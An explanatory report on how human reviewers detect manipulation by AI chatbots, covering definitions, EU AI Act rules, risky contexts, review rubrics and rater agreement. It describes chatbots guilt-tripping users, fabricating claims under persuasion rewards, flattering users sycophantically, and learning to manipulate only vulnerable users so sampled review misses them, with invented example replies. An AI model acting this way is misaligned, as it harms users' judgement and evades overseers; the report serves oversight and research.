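# Human Oversight of Manipulative AI: How Manipulation Is Detected and When It Leads to Redesign or Restriction

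## What manipulation by an AI system is, and who can oversee it

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences their beliefs or actions by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. Rational persuasion instead offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine and reject. Human oversight of manipulation means that people examine what a system writes or what happens to its users, and that someone with the power to correct or limit the system then does so. These systems are mostly chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language.

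Philosophers were writing about manipulation well before chatbots became a concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) traces one of the earliest sustained discussions to a 1986 book on informed consent in medicine, where most ethicists hold that manipulation undermines a patient's consent. Chatbots raise further problems. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that a chatbot can adjust its tactics to each message from the user, that a long exchange can influence someone in steps too small to notice, and that humans do not review the vast quantity of these conversations.

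### Manipulation and its neighbours

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. They call a chatbot's output manipulative if it is likely to convince the user of something by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide), and is also likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

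An invented case shows the difference. A woman asks a health chatbot whether she should start counting calories. The chatbot answers, "It helps some people by showing them what they actually eat. It's a bad idea if you're underweight or have had an eating disorder, and a dietitian can help you decide." She says she would rather not. "That's a reasonable choice," it replies. "If you change your mind, you could try it for a week."

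Now suppose she says she would rather not and gets a different reply: "I'm a little hurt, after all the work we've put into your plan. People who put this off almost always end up ill, and their families pay for it. Your place on the programme goes at midnight, so let's start now." This reply contains several manipulative cues, or identifiable tactics: an appeal to guilt, an unsupported frightening claim, and a false deadline. Some of it is also deception, which El-Sayed and colleagues treat as the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. Making her feel guilty about her family could sway her without instilling any false belief.

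Coercion and nudging are easier to distinguish from manipulation in theory than in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes coercion as forcibly restricting a person's options, and nudging as changing how those options are arranged. If the chatbot threatened to delete the woman's health records unless she signed up, that would be coercion. If the app switched the calorie counter on by default but let her switch it off, that would be a nudge. But philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. The standard example is a surgeon who quotes a 90 per cent survival rate instead of the equally true but less encouraging 10 per cent death rate. Defenders of nudging reply, correctly, that the surgeon has to present the figure in some way, but this does little to settle whether the choice is manipulative. The Stanford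 Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares it to a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival out of the door.

People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as often covert, and some philosophers make hiddenness part of the definition. This requirement seems too strict for oversight. Guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious to their targets, but people still call them manipulation. The woman in the example would probably notice that the chatbot was trying to make her feel guilty, so a reviewer who looked only for hidden influence could not flag that part of the reply.

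Not every appeal to emotion is manipulative. A graphic warning about smoking can frighten people about a real danger. A reviewer therefore needs to check whether the fear fits the facts, rather than mark down every emotional sentence. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that manipulative and legitimate appeals are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. A particular cue is usually easier to judge than a whole conversation.

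### Process harm and outcome harm

Process harm is the wrong that an attempt at manipulation does to a person's decision-making, and outcome harm is the damage that follows if the attempt succeeds. If the woman shrugs off the guilt trip and closes the app, she has suffered process harm but not outcome harm. The same is true if she gives in and counting calories happens to benefit her. Many philosophers would still say that an honest route to the same result would have been better.

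Harm without manipulation is harder for a reviewer to deal with. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the same advice to count calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. They also imagine someone who, for good reasons, gives a child a nutritious meal with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. In such a case, a reviewer would find no cue in the conversation because there was no manipulation, and the harm would come from a fact that never came up.

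So a transcript can reveal process harm, while recognizing outcome harm usually requires knowing something about the person and what they did next. Akbulut and colleagues tested for a link between the two in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They found that propensity, which is how often a model's replies contain manipulative cues, did not consistently predict efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or actions change compared with a control group. A consistent link would have been useful because replies are far easier to inspect than people's lives.

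Research ethics ruled out causing real harm, so the experiments measured changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in. Honest arguments in the same chat could have produced part of those changes. The result means that a count of manipulative cues, whether low or high, is weak evidence of whether a system influences people's decisions, but it does not show that the cues are harmless.

### Three sources, and the trouble with intent

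The most obvious source of manipulation is an instruction. An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on a model, can write standing instructions that the user never sees, and an attacker who gets instructions into the system can do much the same. Akbulut and colleagues reproduced this in two conditions. In one, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it the covert goal but did not ask for cues, and they told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In cases like these, someone wrote the instructions, and overseers can look for them.

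Training can produce manipulation without any such document. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns a numerical reward. Their models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, working from a fixed list of evidence, while a second model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was the shift in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Nobody told the models to lie, but when the juror started out sceptical, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after training. Fabrication also rose in a nutrition-advice exercise that was not part of the training.

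The explanation is that misrepresentation and fabrication accompanied larger shifts in belief, as did some honest strategies such as logical argument, and the reward didn't depend on which kind the models used. Some of the fabrications weren't deception in the ordinary sense, because the models sometimes accepted an invented claim as true to the evidence when Wei and colleagues asked about it outside the persuasive conversation. They also got worse at recognising these inventions as training went on. The models were small, no human sat on the jury, and the same model served as juror and auditor, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots, though the mechanism doesn't obviously depend on those conditions.

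Commercial developers may well reward approval or engagement, though they do not usually reward a shift in belief as such. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta refined social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 generations with engagement as the stated goal, and reports gains of up to 19.4 per cent in engagement depth. This shows that the incentive exists in products with millions of users, but the study did not measure manipulation, so its figures cannot show that the models manipulated anyone.

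The third source is product design, which includes the persona, the notifications and the script for what happens when someone tries to leave. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classes output patterns that steer users towards prolonged or unintended interaction as manipulative design. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that in popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, 37.4 per cent of replies to a user's goodbye contained emotional manipulation, such as guilt or the suggestion that the user was leaving too soon. These replies came after only four messages, which suggests default behaviour rather than something that built up over a long relationship. One app with a mental-health focus produced no such replies, so the pattern is evidently avoidable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a given reply comes from a script or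 from training, and a real product may well combine the sources.

A test for intent works for the first source but fails for the other two. The company that rewards engagement intends engagement, and the designer who wants users to stay may never have thought about making them feel guilty. The Stanford entry describes an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps whichever ones increase the behaviour it targets. It could easily end up with features that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody intended to manipulate users.

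Philosophers have several answers to whether an algorithm without intent can manipulate. One can drop intent from the definition, keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or say that it manipulates in a looser sense. A more interesting option is to call the influence manipulative because the designer took too little care over how it worked. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats intent as one dimension of the concept, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. The case for keeping intent is that without it, a confused model and a con artist end up in the same category. That matters for assigning blame, but it is hard to see how the distinction helps to find the conversations in which someone's judgement is under attack.

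Official wording is unclear about whether manipulation requires intent. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft of the European Union's AI law that covered techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. This seems to make intent unnecessary, but the same sentence required the techniques to be "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". Akbulut and colleagues include "deliberately" in their definition but count cues regardless of intent. El-Sayed and colleagues' own definition is more useful to a reviewer on this point because it depends only on what an output is likely to do and by what means.

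### Who can oversee, and with what power

The user is the only overseer who is always present during the conversation. She reads every reply, knows things about herself that no log contains, and can end the conversation or complain. But she doesn't see the operator's instructions or what the chatbot tells other people, and successful manipulation has already weakened the judgement she would need to spot it.

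A professional who relies on the output can review it a little later, before the advice takes effect. For example, a dietitian who reads a chatbot's summary of a patient's wishes can catch a recommendation that doesn't suit the patient's history. But the summary may include only that the patient "wants to start counting calories", not how the chatbot persuaded her.

The developer's own reviewers deliberately try to make the model fail before release, and read samples of its conversations afterwards. They are the best placed to trace a bad reply to the instructions, training and product settings behind it. But there are too many conversations for them to read, and a sample can miss manipulation that affects only a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models could learn to manipulate the vulnerable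 2 per cent of simulated users and behave properly with everyone else. If each user contributes equally to the logs, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain two with vulnerable users on average, but about 13 per cent of such samples would contain none.

The main advantage of outside evaluators and regulators is that they have no stake in the product's success. Anyone can test a public product, as researchers did with the companion apps by saying goodbye to them. Before release, though, outsiders see only what the developer chooses or is required to show them. Regulators can sometimes demand records after release, but by then people have been using the system for a while.

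*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates oversight, which detects failures and prompts remedies, from control, a term it takes from management research for the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight ultimately needs control if it aims to prevent harm. One of their examples is a factory inspector who rejects faulty products from an automated line. The dietitian is in a similar position: she can protect one patient by striking out a bad recommendation, but the chatbot will treat the next patient in the same way. Manheim and Homewood therefore do not accept the presence of a "human in the loop" as proof of meaningful supervision. Somebody has to show that this person can recognise the failure in time and act on it.

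A trigger is a finding, specified in advance, that obliges a named party to act. That party may make a design change, which corrects the model, its training, its instructions or the product around it. It may also impose a usage restriction, which limits who can use the system, for what, for how long or with which features. The most severe restriction is withdrawing the system.

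## Which contexts count as sensitive or high-impact

Overseers cannot give every conversation the same attention, so they must decide where manipulation would do the most damage. A context is sensitive when the person is unusually vulnerable or the subject is intimate, for example when a widower talks to a chatbot every night about his wife. It is high-impact when it bears on a serious decision about health, money, rights, safety or voting. Many conversations are both, but official lists of risky uses cover the high-impact ones much better.

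### What makes a context risky

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* provide the most useful official criteria. The Commission published them in February 2025 to explain the bans in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. They list considerations for judging whether a harm is "significant": its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people it affects, and how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. The Commission wrote the list for legal cases, but it also helps with deciding where to put reviewers.

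Severity and reversibility should be considered together. A person can cancel a subscription that a chatbot pressured them into buying, but someone it talks out of taking insulin may suffer permanent harm or die. Less severe harm can be enough when the people affected are vulnerable. The Commission notes that a harm that seems minor for most people might be unacceptable for children.

The length and intimacy of the interaction matter because psychological harm can build up unnoticed. The Commission's example is a companion app whose human-like features and emotional cues make users dependent on it. Each message may look harmless on its own, so a reviewer who reads only one exchange could easily miss the problem.

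The number of people reached is harder to weigh. If one per cent of a general chatbot's ten million users are in some kind of crisis, it reaches 100,000 such people, which few specialist products could match. But scale shouldn't outrank severity, or a slightly pushy shopping assistant would get more scrutiny than a small app for people with eating disorders. Akbulut and colleagues found that how far a model sways people varies by domain, so a reassuring result in one domain is a poor reason to neglect another.

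Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of oversight to the level of risk, with examples from health, finance and education. At high or medium risk, a person takes part in the system's decisions as they happen ("human in the loop"). At low risk, a person monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong ("human on the loop"). Human-in-the-loop oversight suits a bank loan, which a person can approve or reject, but not a companion app, where a person would have to approve every message. Monitoring is probably the only practical arrangement for companion apps, yet Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve it for low-risk systems.

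### What Article 5 bans

The AI Act bans two kinds of manipulation in every field, including manipulation by general-purpose chatbots. Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable groups. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding.

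Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all four of its conditions are met, with a plausible causal link from the technique, through the person's behaviour, to the harm.

The rules apply only if someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. They cover providers, which offer a system under their own name, and deployers, which use one under their own authority. Someone who chats with a system for private reasons is not a deployer. Research before release is exempt, so a developer may study manipulative techniques in the laboratory, but tests in real-world conditions are not exempt.

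For the ban to apply, the system must also use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The word "purposefully", which made the draft law unclear about intent, stayed in the final text. The European Commission reads it broadly, as covering techniques that "are designed or objectively aim to influence" people in ways that undermine their autonomy. On this reading, the ban can apply when a system learns to manipulate from its training data, or learns to game human feedback, without anyone intending it. The ban would then cover the sort of behaviour that Wei and colleagues produced by rewarding persuasion.

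But the Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and it gives no clear test for what is incidental. The companion apps that so often manipulated users who said goodbye would be hard to describe that way. The term would fit better if a chatbot did so once in ten thousand conversations.

The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets, though they may consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission borrows a principle from consumer law that the distortion need not have happened yet, as long as there is enough evidence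 that it is likely. A regulator therefore might not have to wait for a controlled experiment.

The last condition is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. It must have occurred or be reasonably likely to occur. Harm does not count if it comes from events in the person's life that the provider could neither foresee nor control.

Suppose the health chatbot from the earlier example uses guilt and a false deadline to get the woman to start counting calories. Those tactics would probably qualify as manipulative or deceptive, and if she signs up because of them, they have distorted her behaviour. The ban could well apply if she has had an eating disorder and a relapse was foreseeable, but it almost certainly doesn't if all she loses is a week's subscription fee.

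Article 5 therefore does not ban most process harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The Commission says the ban does not cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This may be a sensible limit for a law with heavy fines, but it would be a bad rule for a reviewer, who needs to record the subliminal technique whether or not the smoker's health improves.

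Article 5(1)(b) focuses on the person affected rather than the technique. It applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and thereby materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It does not separately require showing that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Commission assumes that these groups may already find such decisions harder.

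Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness cannot, because anyone may be lonely. This makes companion apps harder to regulate, since loneliness is the vulnerability they can most easily exploit. The age category protects a lonely 15-year-old, but a 35-year-old usually has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action. It is hard to know how much of the Commission's broad reading of "purposefully" would be upheld in a real case.

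### Where the law requires human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Its aim, which Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, is to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" that may arise from a system's intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Most high-risk systems qualify because their purpose is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The fields it covers include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that safety law already regulates, such as a medical device.

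Annex III classifies a system by its intended purpose. Systems that fall within a listed field but do not materially affect decisions are exempt from the high-risk category. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* describes this exception as narrow and subject to documentation, and adds that companies can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into modules. A system that qualifies for the exception must still comply with Article 5.

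None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), that moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. In the law's preamble, lawmakers blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance.

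The postponement leaves the existing Article 5 bans in force. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement also does not cover the transparency duty for systems that interact directly with people, which is to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. This duty may prevent one kind of deception, but a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI can still make someone feel guilty for leaving.

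A companion chatbot that works only through text appears to fall outside Annex III, and so outside Article 14 even after December 2027, because companionship isn't one of the listed purposes. However, Annex III does include emotion recognition under biometrics, and the European Commission says that an emotion recognition system remains high-risk even if people use it only in their private lives. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice could therefore need human oversight under Article 14, while one that reads "I feel awful tonight" and replies in the same manipulative way would not.

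Article 5 binds both. The Commission gives companion apps as an example. An app that makes users dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour may fall under the ban, while one that is merely human-like and engaging does not. The Commission also expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards and to tell deployers what human oversight is necessary to avoid prohibited uses. This gives human review some role outside Article 14, although the expectation is much looser than the Article 14 duty, which covers every high-risk system.

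### Why the lists disagree

The lists of risky fields only partly overlap. The Commission gives health, education and elections as examples of "sensitive contexts" when it discusses false information from chatbots. Kandikatla and Radeljić list healthcare, finance, education, manufacturing and transport.

Developers also set their own limits on high-risk use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) states that the model is not meant for high-risk applications without human oversight and expert validation. It gives autonomous decision-making in medicine, law, finance and safety-critical systems as examples. The wording doesn't specify who must provide the oversight. It also leaves room for ordinary advice, since xAI lists answering questions as an intended use, and a person who asks about a drug and then decides for herself hasn't handed the decision to the model.

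Much of the disagreement arises because the lists serve different purposes. Annex III mostly covers decisions that institutions make about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them, while manipulation mostly affects decisions that people make for themselves. An AI system that determines whether a patient is entitled to public healthcare is therefore high-risk, but a general chatbot that talks the same patient out of treatment normally isn't, even though it could do as much harm.

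### Four tools

The criteria and the law give quite different pictures of the same four products:

| Tool | Sensitive? | High-impact? | Article 14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app used by teenagers | Yes | At times | Not if it is text-only |
| Retail investment assistant | Depends on the client | Yes | Probably not |
| Tool that screens job applicants | At times | Yes | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
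| General chatbot asked about medication | Often | Yes | Not normally |

The companion app is the clearest example of a sensitive context. The European Commission warns that children are especially prone to forming attachments to AI systems, and that simulated emotion can distort their understanding of real relationships. The app also becomes high-impact when a teenager brings up self-harm or running away from home. It may still fall outside Article 5 if serious harm is unlikely. Warmth that makes one teenager dependent may not harm another, so an overseer would need to know whether the teenager using the app is sleeping, going to school and seeing friends.

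How much harm the investment assistant could do depends on the client and on what the assistant can do. A wealthy client who puts a small sum into a bad fund can absorb the loss, but a retired client who moves all his savings may never recover them. If the assistant can place trades itself, people also have less time to intervene. Annex III covers credit scoring and risk assessment for health and life insurance, but persuading someone to buy a fund is neither. Article 5 could apply, and the Commission gives the example of a system that targets older people with deceptive investment schemes. EU law on investment services also applies, but Article 14 probably does not require anyone to watch how the assistant persuades clients.

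Article 14 applies most clearly to the screening tool, but manipulation is perhaps the least concern there because applicants may never exchange a word with it. The main danger is unfair rejection, which a reviewer would look for by comparing scores and outcomes instead of reading for guilt trips. The tool could still manipulate applicants if it interviews them, or recruiters if it writes summaries that make a weak reason for rejection sound conclusive. A firm that complies with Article 14 by checking the scores could miss both kinds of manipulation.

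When someone asks a general chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant, the question is high-impact because they may act on the answer within minutes. A sycophantic reply, which agrees with the person at the expense of accuracy, could be as dangerous as a threatening one. The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that leads users into excessive exercise without rest or water, and considers that it would fall under Article 5 even if the provider never intended the harm. If a company sold a chatbot as a medical device, the rules for regulated products could make it high-risk from August 2028. An ordinary chatbot that is asked about medication normally stays outside Article 14.

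### When the context changes mid-conversation

A conversation can quickly become sensitive or high-impact even when the product's purpose stays the same. For example, a man might ask a general chatbot to help him write to his landlord. He mentions that he is deep in debt, then that he hasn't slept for days, and then he asks whether he could take three of his sleeping tablets at once. The conversation is now both sensitive and high-impact. He has also disclosed a financial situation that Article 5(1)(b) may protect.

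The chatbot's status under Annex III stays the same throughout the conversation because its intended purpose has not changed. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose, such as a recruiter that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties that follow. No equivalent rule applies when a user changes the topic, as the man with the tablets did.

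According to the Commission, a chatbot that incidentally makes things up may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor "deployed in" sensitive contexts such as health. It isn't obvious whether the chatbot was deployed in health when the man asked it about his tablets. If such questions count as deployment in health, almost every general chatbot would lose the exemption, since people often ask them about their health. Otherwise, the exemption would cover conversations in which false reassurance could kill someone.

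Providers would be unwise to rely on the lenient reading. The Commission expects them to guard against reasonably foreseeable harm before release, through measures such as safe design, restrictions on use and user controls, and questions about medication are easy to foresee. After release, the provider may be the only party able to notice that a conversation has changed, though the Commission cautions that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring of deployers' activities. A human reviewer who samples only the logs of products with a health label has a similar problem, because she will never see the letter to the landlord or the question about the tablets.

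## How human reviewers judge conversations

A review begins with choosing which conversations to read. A developer can write difficult prompts, script whole situations or sample live traffic, and the choice affects what the result means. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, which newer ones have since replaced, with 660 prompts designed to draw out manipulative behaviour, and found it in 48 per cent of cases on average. One prompt comes from a user who has had a terrible day and has nobody to talk to, and the others are just as pointed, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are manipulative in everyday use. A random sample of live traffic would give a fairer estimate of that rate.

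Reviewers should also read harmless conversations, because a reviewer who knows that every transcript is suspect will probably find manipulation in most of them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot given one of six sets of instructions, four of which included a hidden goal. The reviewers read a sample of conversations from all six.

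### One reply or the whole conversation

Judging one reply at a time is quick and shows which sentence is at fault, but it misses manipulation that is visible only across several replies. DarkBench uses this method, with one prompt and one reply per case.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he wants to leave his job and open a café. It replies that this is a big step and asks what draws him to the idea. He says his wife is worried about their savings, and it answers, "It's hard when someone you love doesn't share your excitement." When he mentions that his accountant thinks the rent is too high, it replies, "It's an accountant's job to be cautious, and you know the neighbourhood better than he does." He asks whether to sign the lease tomorrow, and it says, "You've listened to the people around you and thought this through. It's reasonable to trust your own judgement."

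A reviewer who saw only one of these replies would have little reason to flag it. Each is polite, contains no threat or false deadline, and could be sensible in some other conversation. Together they are sycophantic, because the chatbot treated each warning as a reason to discount the person who gave it and never asked how high the rent was or how long the savings would last. The last reply is also untrue, since the man brushed the warnings aside instead of thinking them through, but a reviewer can tell only by reading the earlier messages.

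OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes a similar difficulty with conversations about self-harm and harm to others, where the signs of risk may be spread across several messages or appear in the middle of ordinary talk. Reading the whole conversation has a drawback too, since a reviewer who reaches the fortieth message may have forgotten an invented statistic in the twelfth. It seems best to mark individual replies first and then answer separate questions about the whole. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface that combines tags on individual replies with a summary of the conversation. However, the summary mostly counts the tactics and hidden incentives behind the tags, so it might show no manipulation in the café conversation.

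### Two rubrics

A rubric is the set of questions that reviewers answer about each reply or conversation. DarkBench has six yes-or-no questions, one for each of its categories: brand bias (favouring the developer's own products), user retention (posing as a friend), sycophancy, anthropomorphization (implying the chatbot is a person), harmful generation, and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it).

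The questions are easy to apply, but they cover manipulation unevenly. The harmful generation category includes writing an essay in praise of starvation diets at the user's request, which is dangerous but doesn't bypass that user's judgement. Yet no category clearly fits the health chatbot's guilt trip and false deadline. Kran and colleagues derived their list mainly from the incentives of companies that sell chatbot subscriptions, and they accept that other products may show other patterns, such as shaming people who decline an offer.

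Shen and colleagues' PUPPET taxonomy would describe the health chatbot's reply much more precisely. It sorts 17 tactics into three families: those that work on emotions, such as guilt and fear; those that work on attention, such as scarcity and presenting one option as the default; and those that work on social norms, such as appeals to authority or popularity. The second stage is to judge whether the influence is wrong, based on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse what they do as a result, and how much power each side has.

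Some of PUPPET's examples of manipulation would be innocent in other conversations. It illustrates gaslighting with "Are you sure that's really what you want?", which a careful adviser might ask before someone transfers their life savings. It illustrates an appeal to authority with a citation of Harvard researchers, but the citation is also evidence if the research exists and is relevant. A reviewer who only matches sentences to tactics will therefore flag a good deal of honest advice.

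A practical rubric could borrow from both by having the reviewer name the tactic, quote the words that contain it, and say whether the claim behind those words is true and relevant. Each question should come with an example that counts and a near miss that doesn't. The rubric should also include space for comments, because reviewers sometimes sense a problem that none of the questions covers.

### Training reviewers and measuring agreement

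New reviewers usually practise on conversations that the team has already labelled, and compare their answers with the agreed ones. Conversations scripted to include manipulation are convenient practice cases, but the scripted behaviour may not appear. For *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) scripted manipulative behaviours into generated conversations and had human coders check whether they had appeared. The coders' labels matched the script substantially but not perfectly.

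After training, reviewers should rate each reply without seeing each other's answers or knowing which model wrote it. Presentation can also affect ratings, so Kran and colleagues shuffled the answer buttons for each annotator to keep a category's position from influencing how often people chose it.

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two reviewers give the same answer, but this can be misleading when manipulation is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 replies. Both flag the same 5, each flags 5 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 replies, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

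Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each reviewer had flagged a tenth of the replies at random, they would both flag a given reply with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

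A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Published levels of agreement on labelling manipulative tactics are close to the level in this example. In Shen and colleagues' study, two trained reviewers chose the same tactic for 55.1 per cent of 98 replies. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.47. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers annotated 100 replies and reached kappas between 0.35 and 0.49.

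Shen and colleagues' reviewers agreed more when they rated whole conversations from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.61 for how manipulative the chatbot was and 0.80 for how far it pursued a hidden goal. They gave the same manipulation score only 35.3 per cent of the time, but on a scale like this, close scores lower alpha less than distant ones. These figures are rough because they come from just 17 conversations. The pattern still makes sense, since two people can agree that a chatbot is pushing a paid product without agreeing on whether a particular sentence relies on guilt or shame.

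Agreement isn't the same as accuracy. Two reviewers who both enjoy flattery may pass every flattering reply and get a perfect kappa.

### OpenAI's clinician review

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger review by experts. It covered conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to an AI system that displaces a person's relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Most of these conversations don't involve manipulation, but a chatbot comes close to it when it encourages someone to prefer it to their friends.

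More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Not all of them graded responses. Some wrote ideal replies, analysed the models' answers or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new GPT-5 model with earlier ones.

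The clinicians found fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o in all three areas. The reduction was 39 per cent for severe mental health symptoms (677 responses), 52 per cent for suicide and self-harm (630), and 42 per cent for emotional reliance (507). They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability, but the percentages are raw agreement, some of which would occur by chance. The amount expected by chance depends on how often the clinicians judged responses undesirable. At 74 per cent agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each clinician judged half the responses undesirable, but only 0.19 if each judged a fifth undesirable.

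The announcement leads with a larger improvement of 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI estimated this figure from live traffic, not the clinicians' grading, by comparing the new model with the August version of GPT-5. In a separate automated test, the new model complied with OpenAI's guidelines on emotional reliance 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous GPT-5.

The clinicians' comparison is good evidence that the new model handled these cases better, but weaker evidence of how safe the model is, because OpenAI chose hard cases and the reductions are relative. If GPT-4o had given an undesired response to 50 of 100 messages about emotional reliance, a 42 per cent reduction would still leave 29. OpenAI also wrote the definitions of good and bad behaviour, although outside experts reviewed them.

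### What disagreement means for a pass mark

Experts can disagree much more than one would expect from OpenAI's percentages. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists had similar training, the same instructions and a calibrated rubric. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the question. Researchers typically treat 0.40 as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

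Some raters gave consistently higher scores than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Interviews showed that they had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. More careful rating would probably not have removed these differences.

Averaging the scores hides this kind of dispute. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and the other two give it 2, the mean is 3. A developer with a pass mark of 3 would approve the response even though two of its three experts scored it below that mark.

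Yes-or-no labels have the same problem. A developer might promise to hold back a model if more than 10 per cent of its replies are manipulative. With the two reviewers from the kappa example, 15 per cent of replies count as manipulative if one flag is enough, so the model fails. If both reviewers must flag a reply, only 5 per cent count and the model passes. The developer has to set the counting rule before anyone sees the results, or it can choose the rule that lets the model pass.

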